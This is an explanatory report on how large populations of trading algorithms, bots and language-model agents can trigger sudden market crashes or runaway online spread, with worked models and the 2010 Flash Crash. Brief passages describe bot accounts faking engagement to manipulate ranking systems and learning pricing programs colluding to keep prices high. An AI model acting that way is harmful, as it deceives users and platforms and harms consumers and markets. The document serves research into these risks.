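# Systemic risks from large populations of interacting AI agents in markets and online discourse

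## Who takes part in markets and online debate, and what a sudden failure is

Software places a large share of the orders on financial exchanges and writes some of the posts on social media. Most of it follows rules that a person wrote in advance. A growing part consists of AI agents, which are programs built on a trained model that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Both kinds of program react to one another as well as to people, and when there are many of them, a market or a public debate can behave in a way that none of their owners intended. A share price may collapse and recover within minutes, or a false report may reach a large audience before anyone has checked it. Such events fall under systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails rather than one of its members. They begin in the ordinary processes by which an exchange turns orders into prices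 and a platform selects the posts that each user sees.

### How one sale moves a price

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers and sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book lists every waiting offer to buy or sell, with its price and quantity. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller accepts, and the spread is the gap between them. Orders that wait in the book are called limit orders, and orders that trade immediately against them are called market orders.

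Gould and colleagues give an example in which an order book has a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. A trader wants to sell four lots immediately (a lot is the smallest quantity the market allows). Buyers at $1.50 want only two, so the trader sells two there, one at $1.49 and the last at $1.48. The bid is now $1.48, and the spread has widened from three cents to five. The trader has received an average of $1.4925 a lot, although the best bid a moment earlier was $1.50. This is called walking the book, which *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) defines as a market order exceeding the quantity waiting at the best price.

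That sale emptied two price levels and part of a third. Suppose instead that buyers wanted only one lot at each of $1.50, $1.49 and $1.48, and that the next buyer down offered $1.40. The same four-lot sale would use up all three levels and finish at $1.40, almost 7 per cent below where it started, without any news about what the asset is worth. The second market has less liquidity, which is the ease of buying or selling a given amount without moving the price much. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* states that a market order moves the price less when more orders are waiting at each price. Gould and colleagues use the economist Albert Kyle's more detailed division of liquidity into tightness (how little it costs to buy and sell again quickly), depth (how large an order must be to shift the price by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a shock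 that carried no information). The second market lacks depth. How long its price stays at $1.40 depends on its resiliency, and so on who comes back to buy.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Market Maker*, defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. For example, it might buy at $1.50, sell at $1.53 and keep the difference. Gould and colleagues explain that it risks being left with stock it does not want and trading with someone who knows more than it does. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly.

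In calm conditions, market makers respond to a large order by placing new orders, so the order book refills at once. *Price fluctuations from the order book perspective* treats this as the normal response in real markets. But when prices drop fast, both of the market maker's risks grow, and the firm has good reason to quote worse prices or none. Trading can therefore be heavy even when the market is illiquid. US regulators drew this lesson from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, according to *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* in the trade publication WatersTechnology. The regulators added that once market makers withdraw, orders trade at "stub quotes", which are placeholder prices far from the market price.

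Exchanges guard against this with trading halts, which are automatic pauses triggered by a large price move. Under the American rules in the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a one-day fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 per cent ends the trading day. Individual stocks have a price band around their average price over the preceding five minutes. No trade may take place outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. With a band of 5 per cent around $1.50, the last lot in the thin book could not have sold at $1.40. The SEC approved a pilot version of these single-stock rules in June 2010 and the price bands in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

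A halt gives traders time to put orders back on the book but doesn't force them to. The broker Fidelity counts four market-wide halts in March 2020, and it warns investors that a price may be well above or below its last level when trading resumes.

### How a post spreads, and what a bot account can do

An online post can reach people by three routes. It goes to the author's followers, some of them repost it to their own followers, and the platform's ranking system may show it to people who follow none of these accounts. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes its main feed as a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere, which a single trained model ranks by the user's predicted engagement.

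Why that model favours a given post is hard for an outsider to establish. X published its ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and has updated it since. But Gregor Wiedemann, commenting in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the code less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions contained explicit preferences that anyone could read, and a trained model has now taken their place. Even the 2023 release had large gaps, in the view of Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

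When an account with 200 followers posts a false claim about a bank, the claim will probably spread no further than those followers. But if one of them has 50,000 followers and reposts it, the audience grows 250-fold in one step, and the replies may cause the ranking model to show the claim to people who follow neither account.

A bot account, meaning a social media account whose posts are wholly or largely produced by software, can intervene at each of these points. It can follow other accounts to make them look popular, repost within seconds, and give the ranking system false signs of interest by liking and replying. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, review the research on Twitter bots and find that they mainly repost and attract fewer followers than people do. Their influence is mostly indirect. They reply to or mention well-connected people soon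 after a doubtful story appears, and they distort the recommendation system's measures of popularity. In the example, a bot would do best to target the one follower who has 50,000 followers.

### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language-model agents

The word "algorithm" covers very different programs. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions such as "if the price falls below $1.45, sell" until a person rewrites them. A learning algorithm changes its own behaviour in response to data. One common method, Q-learning, tries out actions, keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation, and shifts towards those with the highest estimates. In simulations that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, Q-learning programs that set shop prices learned to keep them above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

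A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text. Its operator writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model reads prices, news or posts and produces an order or a reply. No one has written down the rule it follows. Many such agents may run on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained systems are easy to copy, so developers spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Agents with different owners and instructions may then share the same habits. When many agents act alike for such a reason, researchers call this correlated behaviour, whether or not the agents communicate.

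Fixed-rule programs dominate the historical record. They did most of the automated trading in the market breaks of 1987 and 2010 and ran most of the bot accounts in the campaigns of the 2010s. As late as 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues judged that few of the machines in social systems that mix people and machines used sophisticated machine learning, and that those few mostly did narrow tasks. Learning algorithms appear chiefly in simulated markets and in pricing. Language-model agents appear only in recent experiments, the newest simulations and the first observations of agents in use. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets. The old cases therefore show that simple programs are enough to break a market, but not whether language-model agents would do so more easily. Such agents can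 take in a wider range of information than a fixed rule, which might make their actions more varied, but they may also share a model, which might make their actions more alike.

### Why a mixed group behaves differently from a human one

Tsvetkova and colleagues offer a general account of what happens when machines join a human group. They distinguish three orders of difference.

First-order differences arise because machines are faster and more persistent than people, make fewer mistakes, and adapt less. These traits alone change the collective result, even if nobody knows that machines are present. High-frequency trading algorithms, for instance, mostly respond in similar ways to the same public information, so their trades are less varied and more correlated than those of human traders. On most days this helps prices absorb news quickly, but it also means that when some algorithms sell,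 many others sell at the same time.

The second-order effect comes from interactions. People deal with machines differently than with other people, and machines deal with each other at a pace that may leave a person no time to correct an error. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that separates this effect from the first-order one. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each can gain more by cheating. Some played against a person and some against a bot, and the researchers gave them true or false information about which it was. The bots' first-order advantage was that they drew out more cooperation than people did. They lost it when participants were told they faced a bot, which is a second-order effect.

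Third-order differences are changes in how people treat one another when machines are present, or when they suspect machines are present. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that in laboratory markets, the presence of algorithmic traders made human traders behave more rationally, and price bubbles shrank. Someone who believes that half the accounts in an online argument are bots may stop replying to the humans as well, although this is an inference from the framework, not a finding.

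In this framework, a group's stability depends on the number of machines, their place in the network, their speed and the institution's rules, as well as on the machines' design. Adding machines does not necessarily make a group less stable, and in several of the examples it has the opposite effect. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose illustrative cases and did not search the literature systematically, so they can identify mechanisms but cannot estimate how often the harmful ones prevail. They also excluded coordinated networks of bots and treated recommender systems as infrastructure rather than participants, although both matter a good deal in online debate.

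### What counts as a sudden failure

Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system, not just individual parts of it, breaks down, and they take correlated movement among most of the parts as its sign. Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* summarises the routes to a breakdown that they allow for: one large shock that hits everybody at nearly the same time, a chain reaction from one member to the next, or a spillover through weaker and more indirect connections. By contrast, Tsvetkova and colleagues report that when ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, went out of service, other bots and human editors did the work more slowly and the encyclopaedia caught up. They think the system held because its remaining parts were so different from each other.

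Other definitions differ on how long a failure lasts. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* defines systemic risk in financial markets as the risk of a breakdown in people's ability to transact by the customary procedures. This breakdown could last ten minutes. *Defining Systemic Risk* (Hendricks, 2009) gives two definitions, one of which is a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one that self-reinforcing feedback makes difficult to reverse. A flash crash, a very fast and deep fall in price followed by a quick recovery, fits the Atlanta Fed definition but not the equilibrium definition. Flash crashes are therefore much stronger evidence that a market can stop working than that it can stay broken.

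A sudden failure here means a breakdown of a whole market or debate that develops within seconds, minutes or at most hours, and that grows as participants respond to one another. In a market, traders can no longer deal at prices anywhere near those of a moment ago. A lasting fall after bad company results does not count, because the price reflects new information. In online debate, the closest equivalent is a false or artificially amplified message that crowds out other voices, or that people act on, before a correction can reach them. Researchers can date and measure market failures far more precisely than online ones, because a debate has no price to mark the moment.

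Slow harm differs from sudden failure because people have time to notice and respond. Examples include pricing programs that keep prices high for months and bots that gradually deepen political division. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy covers both slow and sudden harm, and lists three ways for groups of agents to fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. Two of the factors bear most directly on sudden failure: network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group, and destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to each other produce dangerous feedback loops.

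A fault at one firm or account is harder to distinguish from a sudden failure, because the failure may well begin with such a fault. The useful test is how much of the damage would remain if nobody else had reacted. In the thicker of the two order books, a careless four-lot sale costs the seller three cents, and trading continues. In the thin one, the same sale pushes the price down to $1.40, and if that price triggers other traders' automatic sell orders, those orders will cause most of the fall that follows.

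### What each kind of evidence can establish

Few AI agents were involved in the failures seen in real markets, and experiments with AI agents have been run in laboratories rather than real markets. Any conclusion about sudden failure among AI agents therefore has to apply findings from one setting to the other, and some kinds of evidence transfer better than others.

A case report reconstructs one event from records. It can prove that a certain failure is possible and often establish the order in which things happened, but it cannot establish how often such failures occur or what other participants would have done in the same minutes. The quality of case reports also varies by field. Regulators can often trace orders to the firms that sent them, but Tsvetkova and colleagues note that detection of bots on social media has built-in limits, because covert bots, hacked accounts and people who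 use automated tools resemble one another. Statistical studies compare many days, stocks or accounts and can show whether automation is associated with calmer or rougher conditions. Establishing cause is harder, because algorithms may make a market volatile or volatility may attract algorithms. To distinguish between these, a researcher needs some outside change, such as an exchange's new trading system. Averages can also easily hide rare disasters.

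Experiments are the best way to establish cause because the researcher decides who meets a bot and who does not, but they involve small groups and low stakes and last about an hour. Simulations can help researchers examine collective dynamics that are hard to observe directly, according to Yasseri and colleagues. They also allow a researcher to raise the share of bots step by step from none to all. The results hold for the simulated agents, but they apply to a real exchange only to the extent that those agents resemble the real participants. If the agents are language models, the results may also change with the model or the wording of the instructions.

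Observing agents in use shows what they did outside the laboratory, but a quiet period proves little if no severe shock occurred during it. Surveys record what people perceive, expect or are willing to report. They can indicate how widely firms have adopted AI, but a firm that reports "using AI in trading" may mean a language-model agent that places its own orders or a program that sorts the morning's news.

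## Theory: how a small change in the participants can cause a sudden failure

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the listings and worked out the cause (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

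Both rules make some sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut other sellers. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a margin.

The product of the two multipliers, 0.9983 and 1.270589, is about 1.268, so both prices rose 26.8 per cent each time both sellers had acted once. At one round a day, a price doubles roughly every three days and climbs from $135 to $23.7 million in about seven weeks. Applying the rules repeatedly to $1,730,045.91, the lower of the two prices Eisen saw on the first day, gives a figure within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that bordeebook was asking by the end of the next day. The prices had to grow, regardless of costs or demand, because the product was above 1. This would have happened with any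 mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent. With a mark-up of 0.1 per cent, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly towards zero.

Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). Whoever stepped in had apparently corrected the price but left the pricing rules running.

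*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody could deduce from the individual parts. The book price barely meets this definition, because anyone who knew both rules could have predicted it by simple multiplication. Nobody can make such a prediction for thousands of programs whose rules are secret or that have no written rules.

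The runaway loop was hardly a market failure. Readers could still buy the book, because Amazon also listed 15 used copies, from $35.54. Nobody else used the prices of the two new copies to set their own or had to trade at those prices, whereas on a stock exchange other people do both.

### A toy market

The booksellers' loop had a fixed strength, but in a financial market a loop's strength depends on who is taking part. A very simple model can show how.

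Suppose bad news lowers a share price by s per cent. A share f of the traders sell whenever the price falls. Their sensitivity, g, is the number of further points the price would lose, for each point already lost, if every trader behaved this way. The initial fall of s then sets off sales that take off another fg × s. Those sales set off more, worth (fg)² × s, and so on. As long as fg is below 1, the steps shrink and the total comes to

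s + fg·s + (fg)²·s + … = s / (1 − fg).

With a shock of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 2, the results are as follows.

| Share who sell on falls (f) | Further loss per point lost (fg) | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | no limit |

Raising f from 0.20 to 0.25 deepens the fall from about 1.7 to 2 per cent, which few people would notice, but raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 doubles the fall. A regulator who watched automated selling spread through this market and extrapolated from the early years would badly underestimate how much the last few percentage points of growth in f deepen the fall.

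The product fg depends on buyers as well as sellers, because g depends on how many buy orders are waiting in the order book. If half of those orders disappear, the same sales move the price about twice as far, and g rises from 2 to 4. In the market where f is 0.25, fg then rises from 0.5 to 1. A 1 per cent shock used to cause a 2 per cent fall, but now the fall has no limit in this market either, although no trader has changed strategy.

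A fall with no limit still takes time. With f at 0.50, each round of selling takes off one more point, so a 20 per cent fall needs 20 rounds. If a round takes a day, as it did on Amazon, somebody will probably notice, but if it takes a second, the fall is over in 20 seconds, before anyone has read the first alert. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and expect more instability where there are more such agents.

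The toy model's main omission is buyers drawn in by low prices. To include them, suppose that all the traders who don't sell on falls are bargain hunters, and let h be the number of points the price would regain for each point lost if everyone were a bargain hunter. The total fall becomes s / (1 − fg + (1 − f)h). With g at 2 and h at 1, a market in which half the traders sell on falls now turns a 1 per cent shock into a 2 per cent fall, and the tipping point for f rises from 0.50 to about 0.67.

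That is a big improvement, but it depends on the buyers staying. At f = 0.55, the price falls by just under 3 per cent if they stay and without limit if they leave. Cespa and Vives (2023) describe what normally keeps them in the market. When liquidity is short, traders who want to deal immediately hold back because of the cost, while those who supply liquidity see an opportunity and supply more. In crashes this mechanism seems to fail. It can fail, for example, when traders cannot see the flow of orders and so cannot tell whether a low price is a bargain or a sign of trouble.

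The toy model is unrealistic in other ways too. Real sellers run out of shares, exchanges halt trading, and traders differ in how quickly and strongly they react. Some also foresee the others' sales and act first, which can make the fall smaller or larger. So the formula can't be used to predict how far an actual market would fall, and the tipping point of 0.50 comes entirely from setting g at 2. But the curve doesn't need that value of g to steepen, because it steepens wherever each loss causes a proportional further loss.

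Reposts on social media add up in the same way. If each repost leads on average to 0.8 more, 100 initial reposts grow to a total of 500. At 0.9 they grow to 1,000, and at 1 only the size of the audience limits the total. Bot accounts that repost on sight raise this average directly, and they raise it further if the ranking system counts their activity as genuine interest. Boredom and corrections slow the spread, as buyers slow a sell-off in the market. Experiments are needed to determine whether real groups of people or language models have a tipping point of this kind.

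### Selling that other traders mistake for news

In the toy model, nothing dramatic happens until there are many automatic sellers. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) studies a crash in which the amount of automatic selling was relatively small. Many people blamed the stock market crash of October 1987 on portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy that sells after the market has fallen and buys after it has risen, but traditional models could not explain how so little selling had caused so large a drop.

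In Gennotte and Leland's model, traders learn from prices. When a price falls, a trader with no private information has to guess whether the sellers know something bad about the company or are selling automatically under a hedging rule that has nothing to do with it. If she can't tell the two apart, she will mistake some of the automatic selling for bad news, lower her estimate of what the share is worth, and buy less. The lower price then doesn't attract the buyers who would normally stop the fall. This makes markets much less liquid than in traditional models, and the price can jump even with relatively little hedging.

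It is easiest to see where such a jump comes from in a simplified version by Ozsoylev (2007), in *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*. There the price p settles where

p + A·h(p) = Q.

Q sums up the news and ordinary trading. h(p) is now the number of shares that portfolio insurers sell when the price is p, and A is how far the price must drop for other traders to buy one more share.

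Suppose the insurers sell nothing while the price is $98 or more. They sell steadily more as the price falls from $98 to $94, by which point their sales have lowered it by $6 in total. If Q falls from $100 to $98, the price falls by the same amount. If Q then falls one more cent, to $97.99, the only price that satisfies the equation is $91.99, which is $6.01 lower than before.

After a crash, the price stays in the lower range until Q rises above $100, and then jumps from $94 to $100. When Q is between $98 and $100, the price therefore depends on whether there has just been a crash. The toy market has no such dependence. This kind of crash is much closer than an ordinary flash crash to Hendricks's definition of systemic risk, a shift to a worse equilibrium that is hard to reverse. Gennotte and Leland compare their model to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes cause abrupt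 effects.

In this example, the insurers' sales over a $4 range of prices lower the price by $6, or $1.50 for each dollar lost. A jump requires this figure to be more than $1, which is the toy model's condition that fg exceed 1. Mistaken inference makes that condition much easier to meet. If other traders cut their own estimates by 50 cents for every dollar of unexplained fall, each sale by an insurer moves the price twice as far, and half as much hedging produces the same jump.

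It would partly help if everyone knew about the automatic selling. Ozsoylev assumes that all traders know the insurers' rule, and he restricts the rule so that the price cannot jump, but the price still overreacts to news. He also cites a count in which nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 since 1947 were falls, and he offers a reason why crashes outnumber surges. A stop-loss order, the simplest form of hedging, sells as the price falls, and there is no matching order that buys as it rises.

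In the model of Jacklin and colleagues (1992), which Ozsoylev summarises, traders make their mistake before the crash. They underestimate how much hedging is going on, the price rises too far as a result, and the crash comes when they find out. The crash is then a correction, so one would not expect the price to bounce back. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) wrote in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that there was still no compelling quantitative explanation of how such seemingly small sales moved such a liquid market, and they looked for one in a different theory of how trades move prices. Gennotte and Leland's mechanism is therefore a possible but not established cause of the 1987 crash.

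The risk that other traders mistake sales for news may matter more for language-model agents than it did for portfolio insurers. An insurer followed a fixed rule, so it could prevent this by announcing its sales in advance. The owner of a language-model agent often doesn't know what the agent will sell until it has sold, and may not be able to say afterwards whether the agent had found real information or merely reacted to the tone of a headline.

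### How many independent agents a crowd contains

In the toy market, f was a fixed number. In practice the share of traders who sell varies from one piece of news to the next, and how much it varies depends on how alike the traders are.

If 100 traders each have a 10 per cent chance of selling on a given kind of headline and decide independently, about ten will sell, give or take three, and the number will almost never reach 50. If their decisions instead have an average correlation of 0.70, the average number of sellers is still ten, but the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 25. Hardly anyone sells after most headlines, but most of the traders sell after a few of them. A market that tips when half its traders sell is therefore safe with independent traders but not with correlated ones, even though each trader is equally likely to sell in both cases.

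Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent agents. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n. If the estimates have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent estimates, namely

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten agents count as ten independent agents when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so a crowd of any size with a correlation of 0.70 is equivalent to at most about 1.43 independent agents.

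*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for language models in a small prediction market, where traders buy shares in possible answers and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of how likely each answer is. The traders were ten agents running on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each started with $100, saw the current price, and bet when its stated confidence was higher than that price. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer.

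The ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.696 between the agents, which gives an effective number of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.696) ≈ 1.38. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent of a single agent working alone. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the number of agents rose from five to 40.

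Part of the correlation came from how the models had been trained. Developers commonly finish a model with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train it to favour the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model from before and after this step. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent. Each agent improved while the group became more uniform, so better agents may not make a safer group.

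Mixing models from four families lowered the average correlation between agents on different models to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, but ten such agents are still worth far fewer than ten independent ones.

These numbers may not carry over to a stock market. The models are small by current standards, and Begin and colleagues concede that a test full of misconceptions may inflate the correlation, since models trained on similar text will have picked up similar errors. They also measured wrong answers to quiz questions rather than decisions to sell. However, they cite a survey of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which correlated errors were widespread and increased with capability. Wang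 and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, list further measurements, including stock-price predictions that move together across eight models, and test such agents in a simulated market. The figure of 1.4 is specific to one model and one quiz, but the finding that copies of a model make the same mistakes looks fairly solid.

People's judgments can become correlated in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source.

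Correlation removes the averaging that normally cancels individual mistakes, so a group of copies behaves as well or as badly as the model they share. It does not cause a crash by itself. A thousand copies of a model that buys whenever prices fall would steady the market, at least until they ran out of money.

### Agents that learn from each other

So far, the agents' rules have stayed the same while prices moved. When agents learn, their rules change too, and the group may never settle into a stable state. Hammond and colleagues describe such a group as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of the market, plus the agents' strategies if they adapt.

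A textbook equation, which is not a model of any real market, illustrates what can then happen. Let x be the share of traders, between 0 and 1, who use a strategy that spreads when few people use it and loses its appeal when many do. Suppose the share in the next period is a·x(1 − x), where a measures how strongly traders react to recent results.

With a at 2.8, x settles at about 0.64 and stays there. With a at 3.2, it cycles forever between about 0.51 and 0.80. With a at 4, it neither settles nor repeats itself, and tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones. After ten periods, a market that starts with x at 0.300 is at 0.04, while one that starts at 0.301 is at 0.62. Mathematicians call this chaos. The equation fixes every step, with no randomness, but nobody can measure the starting point well enough to predict far ahead.

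As a rises past 3, disturbances stop dying out and the system cycles instead of settling. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in the behaviour of the whole system caused by a small change in a condition.

Hammond and colleagues collect results showing that learning programs can do all of these things. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that pricing programs have used in simulations, finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one program learns alone. When several programs with partly conflicting aims learn at once, they can cycle through strategies without settling, because each one's best reply keeps changing as the others learn. This can stop an institution from working as intended even if nothing collapses. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which should make it best for everyone to bid what the item is worth to them. Paes Leme and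 colleagues (2024) found that automated bidders in such auctions can be unstable and fail to arrive at those bids.

Hammond and colleagues cite several studies, including Galla and Farmer (2013), which found that chaos can occur in a wide range of settings where agents learn from one another. Later work suggests that chaos can become the norm as the number of agents increases. If that holds outside the models, a regulator would learn little about how a thousand agents will behave by testing them in pairs.

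The phase transitions that Leonardos and Piliouras (2022) studied come closest to a sudden failure. They varied the exploration setting of learning agents, which governs how often an agent tries something other than what currently looks best. Small changes to this setting could drastically alter how many equilibria the game had and which of them were stable. In theory, the resulting loss to the agents had no upper bound. This can happen without any agent joining or leaving. A software update that makes many trading programs explore slightly less would be a small change of this kind.

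Hammond and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to relying on any of this. Nearly all of the work, theoretical and empirical, concerns small, abstract games played by simple systems with simple learning rules. They also wrote in early 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the day. Groups of advanced agents were still rare then, so the lack of observations is weak evidence either way.

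Most of the results on cycles and chaos assume agents that keep updating their strategies as they play, so they may not apply to language-model agents. A language model in use normally has fixed weights. It adapts within a task through the text it reads and the notes it keeps, and between tasks when its developer retrains it or its owner rewrites its instructions. Nobody has established whether this kind of adaptation produces the same dynamics as Q-learning, or how quickly it would do so. Feedback loops and price jumps can arise either way, because they need no learning. The two booksellers' pricing rules were each a single multiplication.

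## The 2010 Flash Crash: the official inquiry and the trading records

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is probably the best-documented sudden failure of a real market. US share indices had already lost more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, spent nearly five months reconstructing the afternoon and reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited text of their summary.

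### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The crash started in the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors use it to bet on US shares as a whole or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago, and market-wide moves in share prices tend to appear there first.

Investors had been nervous all day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

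At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company. MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not disrupted the markets intentionally. The seller used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. Such programs can take account of price, time and volume, but this one was set only to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price and with no minimum time for the sale. Within the previous year the same company had made another sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly through algorithms that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

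High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and they had soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. As a group, they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the E-mini fell roughly 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock exchanges by buying the cheap futures and simultaneously selling either the shares in the index or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY also fell about 3 per cent.

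The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

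At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard in the exchange's software, called Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price outside a set range, six index points for the E-mini. During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders were executed. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

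### Shares at a penny

The worst minutes for individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Prices had fallen past limits that many trading firms had built into their systems, so the systems stopped automatically and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected that the prices were wrong, and others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades, which could leave a firm holding shares it thought it had sold.

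Many firms therefore quoted worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Dealers who normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added sellers just as buyers were leaving. Stop-loss orders added more selling. In some shares and funds, the only quotes left were market makers' stub quotes, which are placeholders. Sellers there received a cent or less a share, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share.

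Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. But about two billion shares changed hands in those 20 minutes, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

Pauses thus had opposite effects in the two markets. The halt in Chicago stopped everyone from trading, so buyers could return before any more selling took place. In the stock market, firms paused individually, each for a sensible reason, and their buy orders disappeared while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Together, these pauses removed most of the buyers in some shares.

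### Why selling in proportion to volume made a loop

A seller who limits sales to a fixed share of trading volume is trying not to move the price, on the assumption that heavy trading means many buyers and makes it safe to sell faster. This assumption fails when traders repeatedly resell the same contracts to one another, because volume then no longer reflects how many people want to own them.

Suppose the algorithm sells 100 contracts to a high-frequency trader, who sells them to another, who sells them to a third. Only 100 contracts have come onto the market, but the exchange has recorded a volume of 300. The algorithm therefore sells 27 contracts in the next minute, 9% of that volume. If the first buyer had kept the contracts, the algorithm would have sold only nine. High-frequency traders then resell the 27 among themselves too. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post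 published the day after the official report, calls this positive feedback because the first sales raised the volume, and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster.

How far this can go depends on how often each contract changes hands. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the algorithm, and let k be the number of trades each contract it sells goes through before reaching somebody who keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

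B + 0.09k·V,

and it settles at B / (1 − 0.09k) when 0.09k is below 1. With k at 1, volume ends up only 10 per cent above B. With k at 5 it ends up 82 per cent above, and with k at 10 it reaches ten times B. Beyond about 11 trades per contract it never settles. This is the curve of the toy market, with 0.09k in place of fg.

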